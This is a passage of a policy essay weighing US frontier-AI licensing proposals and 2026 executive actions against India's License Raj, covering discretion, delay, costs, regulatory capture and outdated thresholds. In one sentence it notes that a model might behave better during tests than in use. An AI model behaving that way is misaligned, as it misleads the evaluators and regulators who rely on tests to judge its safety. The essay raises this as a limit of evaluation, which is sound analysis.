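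The charge of de facto licensing grew out of these events. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Krishnan disagreed. He said the government only wanted a few days' head start on a very small number of models, and that the companies were glad to cooperate. When Quinn asked whether the government could block a release, he did not say no, but called the question theoretical, saying no lab wanted to release a dangerous model.

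The June 12 directive was an order against two particular models, and no law requires the next developer to apply for anything. But a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product has a strong reason to ask first. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for that pressure, though not for developers' legal position. Like Indian developers in 2024, these developers also face rules that outsiders cannot read.

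Most of the later proposals also stop short of a license. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body led by the United States that would review new models. According to Quinn, each review would take up to 30 days. Krishnan liked the idea because he saw it as self-regulation, similar to the film industry's rating of its own movies. Such a review would be a license in the strict sense only if the law required the body's approval.

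Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators who test models would not need a license either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

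Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would amount to a license only if developers needed clearance before they began. The waiting period would slow every developer it covered, even if the government had no objection to the model.

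Rules of this kind still depend on someone's judgment. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation. He finds testing internal models before they help build their successors more practical than banning self-improving AI, which nobody has defined clearly. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had passed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was voicing an old suspicion that a leading company is asking for rules its rivals will find harder to meet. The plan would bind Anthropic too, and the government had already shut down two of Anthropic's models that year.

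## Which of the License Raj's failures would AI licensing repeat?

The main proposals for licensing frontier AI would not limit total output or close the market to foreign goods, two of the License Raj's most damaging features. Licensing would probably still bring back, in some form, official discretion, delay, and costs that fall hardest on small firms. Incumbents could capture the regulator, and rules could stay in force after they stop being useful. How serious these problems became would depend on details that most proposals leave open.

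### What the licenses are for

India licensed factories to control where investment went, and a new scooter plant posed little danger to its neighbors. The case for licensing AI, by contrast, is that a developer can put other people at risk. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer bears little of the loss, so it may take less care than the public would want. Someone who rejects industrial planning entirely can still accept this argument, which is also the usual one for regulating pollution.

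In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared an AI license to the permissions governments already require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and only where other regulation looked inadequate.

India drew a similar line when it dismantled the License Raj. The Government of India's *Statement on Industrial Policy* (1991) kept compulsory licenses for 18 industries, citing security and strategy, social concerns, safety and the environment, hazardous products, and "articles of elitist consumption." The industries were coal, petroleum products, alcoholic drinks, sugar, animal fats and oils, tobacco, asbestos, plywood and similar wood products, hides and leather, furs, cars, paper, aerospace and defense equipment, explosives and matches, hazardous chemicals, drugs,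 entertainment electronics, and household appliances such as refrigerators.

Color televisions and refrigerators were presumably listed as luxuries, a leftover from the old planning. Later governments removed most of the 18. The Government of India cut the licensed industries from 14 to nine in 1997–98 and reported a year later that only five items remained, for reasons of health, strategy and security. As of August 2020, India Briefing's *Industrial Licensing in India* listed tobacco, defense and aerospace equipment, hazardous chemicals and industrial explosives. India gave up licensing as a way to plan investment but kept it for a few dangerous or sensitive goods.

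A license does not protect people unless officials check for danger. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had an industrial license for its pesticide plant at Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in December 1984.

Licenses meant to protect the public can also end up serving the companies that hold them. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes how this happened with radio spectrum in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). Spectrum licenses were supposed to prevent interference between signals, and broadcast licenses were also supposed to promote competition and a range of voices. The industry got many of these public duties weakened or removed, and Wheeler says the licenses came to protect their holders' business interests. But a spectrum license necessarily shuts others out because spectrum is scarce, and Wheeler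 notes that AI models are not.

### Scarcity and foreign competition

An Indian license was valuable because officials limited total capacity. The main American proposals do not limit how many developers may hold a license or how many models they may release. Hazari suspected the Birlas of collecting licenses to keep rivals out, which a company could not do without a cap.

An uncapped license would let any developer that passes the tests enter the market. It could still protect incumbents, but only to the extent that passing takes newcomers money and time.

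India's import controls stopped buyers from turning to foreign scooters if the local ones were poor. An AI license would have the same effect only if it kept foreign models out. If foreign developers can sell without a license, they will push licensed firms to improve, but they may also bring in the danger that lawmakers wanted to prevent. If foreign developers need a license too, officials can use it to favor domestic companies.

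Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warned that countries with looser rules could attract AI laboratories, and they thought common international rules would matter more for AI than for medicines. But competition between countries doesn't always weaken standards. European drug regulation was once looser than American, and Europe moved toward the stricter system.

### Discretion and delay

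Indian officials had wide discretion because nobody told them which of the plan's aims took priority. AI regulators could have the single aim of preventing serious harm and still have wide discretion, because the risk is hard to measure.

Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with medicines. A drug is a fixed molecule, and researchers know to look for problems such as liver damage and can estimate how often they occur. An AI model can change after approval, because developers and customers can train it further or connect it to other software, so officials have to decide when it has become a new product. India had a simpler version of this problem, since a new brand could count as a "new article" that needed its own license.

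AI tests are also less reliable. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly look for dangers already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in use. And while a failed drug usually goes unused, someone could steal an unreleased model, so requiring approval only at release may be too late.

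Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out that drug-style approval could work for AI. The American system for medicines took most of a century to develop, and the original 1906 law allowed the government to act against most drugs only after they were on sale.

Much of the delay in India came from the queue for foreign exchange, which AI developers would not face. But the 1991 statement also blamed "endemic delays" on case-by-case approval of agreements to use foreign technology, and AI officials would probably judge models case by case too. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90 in a draft, according to Lawfare. Even with a short review, the whole process could be long. In drug regulation, Carpenter and Ezell note, most of the cost comes from the experiments a company must run before the agency decides.

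### Fixed costs, enforcement and capture

Suppose a license costs $20 million in tests, security and legal work, whatever the size of the model. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting runs below $500 million would spare the smaller developer this cost, but it would also give a firm planning a $510 million run a reason to shrink it below the threshold.

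Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, think licensing has a deeper problem because governments could not enforce it for long. People who want to misuse AI will not apply for a license, so officials would have to watch data centers for unreported training runs. The cost of training a model to any given level of ability also keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they expect it to delay the problem by a few years at most.

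Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models. If thousands of apps depend on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. The company that owns the model also gains influence over public debate, because it decides what the model can output.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replied that these two claims conflict, because a rule that developers can ignore would do little to stifle competition. He allowed that licensing might hold some developers back but not enough to achieve its purpose. He also thought the points about concentration did not address the fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

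The middle case is plausible because the two claims are about different people. A startup with investors will obey the law or give up, while a criminal group may do neither. Carpenter and Ezell point out that frontier models have become more expensive to train, and that the companies supplying the computing power could notice such large training runs. A license might therefore work at the frontier for a while, then become unenforceable for each ability as models with that ability become cheap to train.

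Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. If so, the concentration that critics fear would make licensing easier to run, which is awkward for its supporters.

Capture is also more likely with few firms if those firms understand the technology much better than the regulator does. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, gave this warning themselves. They added that even expert regulators can strengthen incumbents, that acting too early could lock in poor rules, and that heavy burdens could slow safety research.

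Their suggested protections include help with costs for small developers, independent expertise, and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated. The waiting period would make it harder for firms to win favor by hiring retired officials, a practice Krueger described.

### Rules that go out of date

The License Raj lasted 25 years after Hazari questioned the need for its near-monopolies. Some related controls lasted longer. India Briefing notes that the government reserved products such as pickles, padlocks and wax candles for small producers until April 2015, so large firms could not freely make them.

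AI rules could become outdated much faster. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many larger models at math and coding. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

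A rule triggered by a model's dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large developers, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Officials could then examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI, without first deciding what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on how strict the duties should be.

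India's monopolies law was a rule of this general type. The government didn't raise the law's asset threshold until 1985, so inflation brought more and more firms under it. Any dollar threshold for AI developers would need regular updating for the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach could miss serious risks if small developers learn to build dangerous models.

### When would licensing be worth the cost?

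Suppose licensing costs the economy $20 billion a year, counting delay and lost competition as well as paperwork. Suppose also that each year there is some chance, *p*, of an AI disaster that would cause $5 trillion in losses, and that licensing would prevent a fifth of that chance. The expected benefit each year is:

0.2 × *p* × $5 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

Licensing breaks even when *p* is 2 percent. If *p* is actually 1 percent, licensing costs twice as much as it saves. If licensing reduces *p* by only a tenth, the break-even point rises to 4 percent.

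Indian history is evidence only about the $20 billion cost. It suggests that governments can easily underestimate such costs, because a factory that never opens does not appear in any budget. It cannot show how likely an AI disaster is, how bad it would be, or how much of the danger a license would remove. Two people who agree about what went wrong in India could still disagree about AI licensing if one puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent.

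### Which remedies address which failures?

Lawmakers could write a licensing law to avoid particular failures, although each remedy has its own weakness.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on the number of licenses | Rents from scarcity | Few firms may enter if the tests cost too much |
| Published criteria | Official discretion | Developers may train models to pass the tests |
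| Deadlines for decisions | Delay | Officials may reject a model because they are short of time |
| Court review | Arbitrary or biased decisions | Cases are slow, and judges may defer to officials on security |
| Size threshold | Fixed costs for small firms | A small developer may build a dangerous model |
| Expiry date for the law | Controls that outlast their purpose | Legislators may renew the law out of habit |
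| Rules on developers instead of models | Outdated technical thresholds and disputes over what counts as a new model | Large firms may split up their spending to avoid the rules |

Deadlines are especially hard to get right. India set time limits, but applicants could still wait several years for the later approvals. A law could approve applications automatically when officials miss the deadline, but few people would want a dangerous model released because an office was short of staff. The law could instead let officials extend the deadline once, with written reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

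### Is informal control closer to the License Raj?

The American arrangements of 2026 lack several of these protections. On paper, the June order was "conspicuously hands-off," as Lawfare put it. But the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," and the details of its process are classified, according to Just Security.

The administration previewed its unpublished framework to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covered among the unanswered questions.

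The government also appears to have gone beyond reviewing models. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. If CNBC's sources are right, this is the closest American parallel to the License Raj, because officials are deciding which firms get a valuable input, much as Indian officials did with import licenses.

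This informal system's procedures are in some ways worse than the License Raj's. India had a public law and a known committee, and Hazari could use Indian records to count how many approvals each business house received. Outsiders cannot make a similar count of American decisions. But the American system is far narrower. It concerns a small number of models and does not limit the industry's output. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the administration also planned to exempt lower-cost open models.

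A license created by Congress could be more open and give developers a clear right of appeal. It would also bind every developer it covered and be harder for a later government to undo than an executive order. Some secrecy is reasonable in either system, because publishing tests of hacking ability could help attackers. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can appeal.
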